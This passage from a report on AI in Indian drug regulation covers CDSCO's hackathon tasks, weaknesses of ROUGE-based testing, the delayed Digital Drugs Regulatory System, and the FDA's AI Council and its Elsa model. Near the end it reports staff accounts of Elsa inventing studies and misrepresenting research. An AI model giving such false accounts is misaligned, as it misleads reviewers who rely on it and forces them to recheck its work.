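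| Compare versions | Highlight a dose that has changed from 10 mg to 20 mg, but treat a corrected typo as minor |
| Draft inspection reports | Turn handwritten notes into CDSCO's standard form |

IndiaAI illustrates the first task with an invented patient, a 38-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes who is admitted to a named Delhi hospital on 2 January 2026 after a severe allergic reaction to a trial drug. In the first step, the software replaces her name, age, diagnosis, hospital and admission date with codes. In the second, it permanently makes the details less specific, so she becomes a patient aged 35 to 40 with "a metabolic condition", admitted to a hospital in North India in early 2026. The software also removes the sponsor's name.

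The second version protects her privacy well but is much less useful for judging the drug, because a reviewer could no longer tell how soon after a dose the reaction began or that she had diabetes. CDSCO would need to keep the original for safety reviews and use the second version for purposes such as sharing data.

Applying the FDA's framework would reveal a weakness in the draft rules' tests. Teams could show that their software summarises well by reporting scores on collections of news articles. One of the measures, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. Leaving out the word "not" would barely lower a summary's score, but could turn a safety warning into reassurance. News articles are also poor test data for software that will summarise drug applications. In the second stage, up to ten teams spend five days at CDSCO's office working with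 anonymised or artificial CDSCO data, which should be a better test.

The winner could receive up to ₹10 lakh (1 million rupees) and a one-year contract worth up to ₹50 lakh to develop and install the software. Submissions were due by 10 May 2026. IndiaAI doesn't seem to have announced any winners by early December, and Startup Grants India's *CDSCO-IndiaAI Health Innovation Acceleration Hackathon* had found no selection list it could verify.

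On 30 July Raghuvanshi said CDSCO was piloting AI across its regulatory processes, according to BioSpectrum India's *CDSCO is piloting AI across regulatory processes to create data-driven regulatory system* (2026). He didn't say which processes the pilots cover or whose software they use, so it isn't clear whether they came out of the hackathon.

None of the six tasks involves judging a company's model. A completeness checker could confirm that the start-up had attached a report on its heart model, but a person would still have to decide whether the test compounds resembled the new drug. Faster paperwork could give reviewers more time for such questions. But an officer who read only an AI summary of the report could miss the model's main limitation if the summary left it out.

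### The Digital Drugs Regulatory System

CDSCO plans to replace its separate online portals with one, the Digital Drugs Regulatory System (DDRS). It would handle applications for drugs, devices and cosmetics, let companies follow the progress of their applications, and track medicines from the factory to the pharmacy. ThePrint's *India's drug approval system set for big digital overhaul* (2026) reports that officers now re-enter or recheck data that companies have already filed elsewhere, and that one portal has shown applicants a licence number belonging to a different company in another state.

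The official dates for the new system are confusing:

| Date | Announcement | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | CDSCO invites expressions of interest; the ministry hopes to finish the first phase in a year | First phase in late 2024 |
| 13 April 2026 | CDSCO invites bids for a system to be delivered in phases over 18 months | Full system about 18 months after work begins |
| 30 July 2026 | Raghuvanshi promises the first phase within 18 months | First phase by the end of January 2028 |
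| 18 September 2026 | Raghuvanshi aims to "start" the system within a month | Something begins by mid-October 2026 |

The 2023 entries come from CDSCO (2023) and Fortune India. The September date most likely meant when the chosen company would start building the system. It can't have meant a working system, because CDSCO was still choosing among 12 bidders. Raghuvanshi said officials would check the financial side of the bids over the next seven to ten days, as Koul reported in Business Standard.

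On that reading, a company that began in mid-October 2026 would finish the full system around April 2028, a few months after the date Raghuvanshi gave in July for the first phase. Both dates can be met only if CDSCO completes the remaining phases quickly.

By early December, the press had reported neither a contract nor a launch. On 23 November, CDSCO was still changing the format of licence numbers on one of the old portals, according to Mint's *India to standardize drug manufacturing licence numbers* (2026). The new system also depends on the states joining, which may delay it further. Financial Express' *Drug testing portal yet to gain traction* reported that only five of the 16 states and territories that had sought to join CDSCO's existing drug-testing portal had completed the process.

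The DDRS matters for AI evidence mainly because, according to Rahul Koul, Raghuvanshi expects the portal to bring researchers into contact with CDSCO earlier, from phase 1 and potentially from the discovery stage. A start-up could then ask which records of its heart model to keep while it still has them, but CDSCO would need someone who could answer.

### The FDA's AI council and Elsa

The FDA's drug centre created an AI Council in 2024 to coordinate its own use of AI and its policy on AI in drug applications. CDSCO has not announced a similar permanent body. The expert panel could become one, but its public description covers only AI in drug discovery.

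The FDA's best-known internal tool is Elsa, a large language model launched across the agency in June 2025. Elsa helps staff with tasks such as writing and summarising reports, much like some of the software in the Indian hackathon. In December 2025 the FDA announced plans to expand its use of AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks, to support product reviews, inspections and administration, according to Bilodeau.

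In July 2025 CNN reported that FDA employees had seen Elsa invent studies and misrepresent real research. The FDA's commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, replied that he hadn't heard those specific concerns and that staff didn't have to use the tool. The agency's AI chief, Jeremy Walsh, acknowledged that Elsa could hallucinate like other large language models.

Since both men left, the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, has said AI remains a top priority. But Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official, told Bilodeau in July 2026 that it was unclear who was leading and governing the agency-wide work.

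Makary's reply doesn't help a reviewer who chooses to use Elsa and gets a false citation. The reviewer has to check the original papers and loses some of the time the tool saved. CDSCO's officers would likewise have to check summaries of company files against the originals, and would need to know the subject well enough to notice what a summary had left out.
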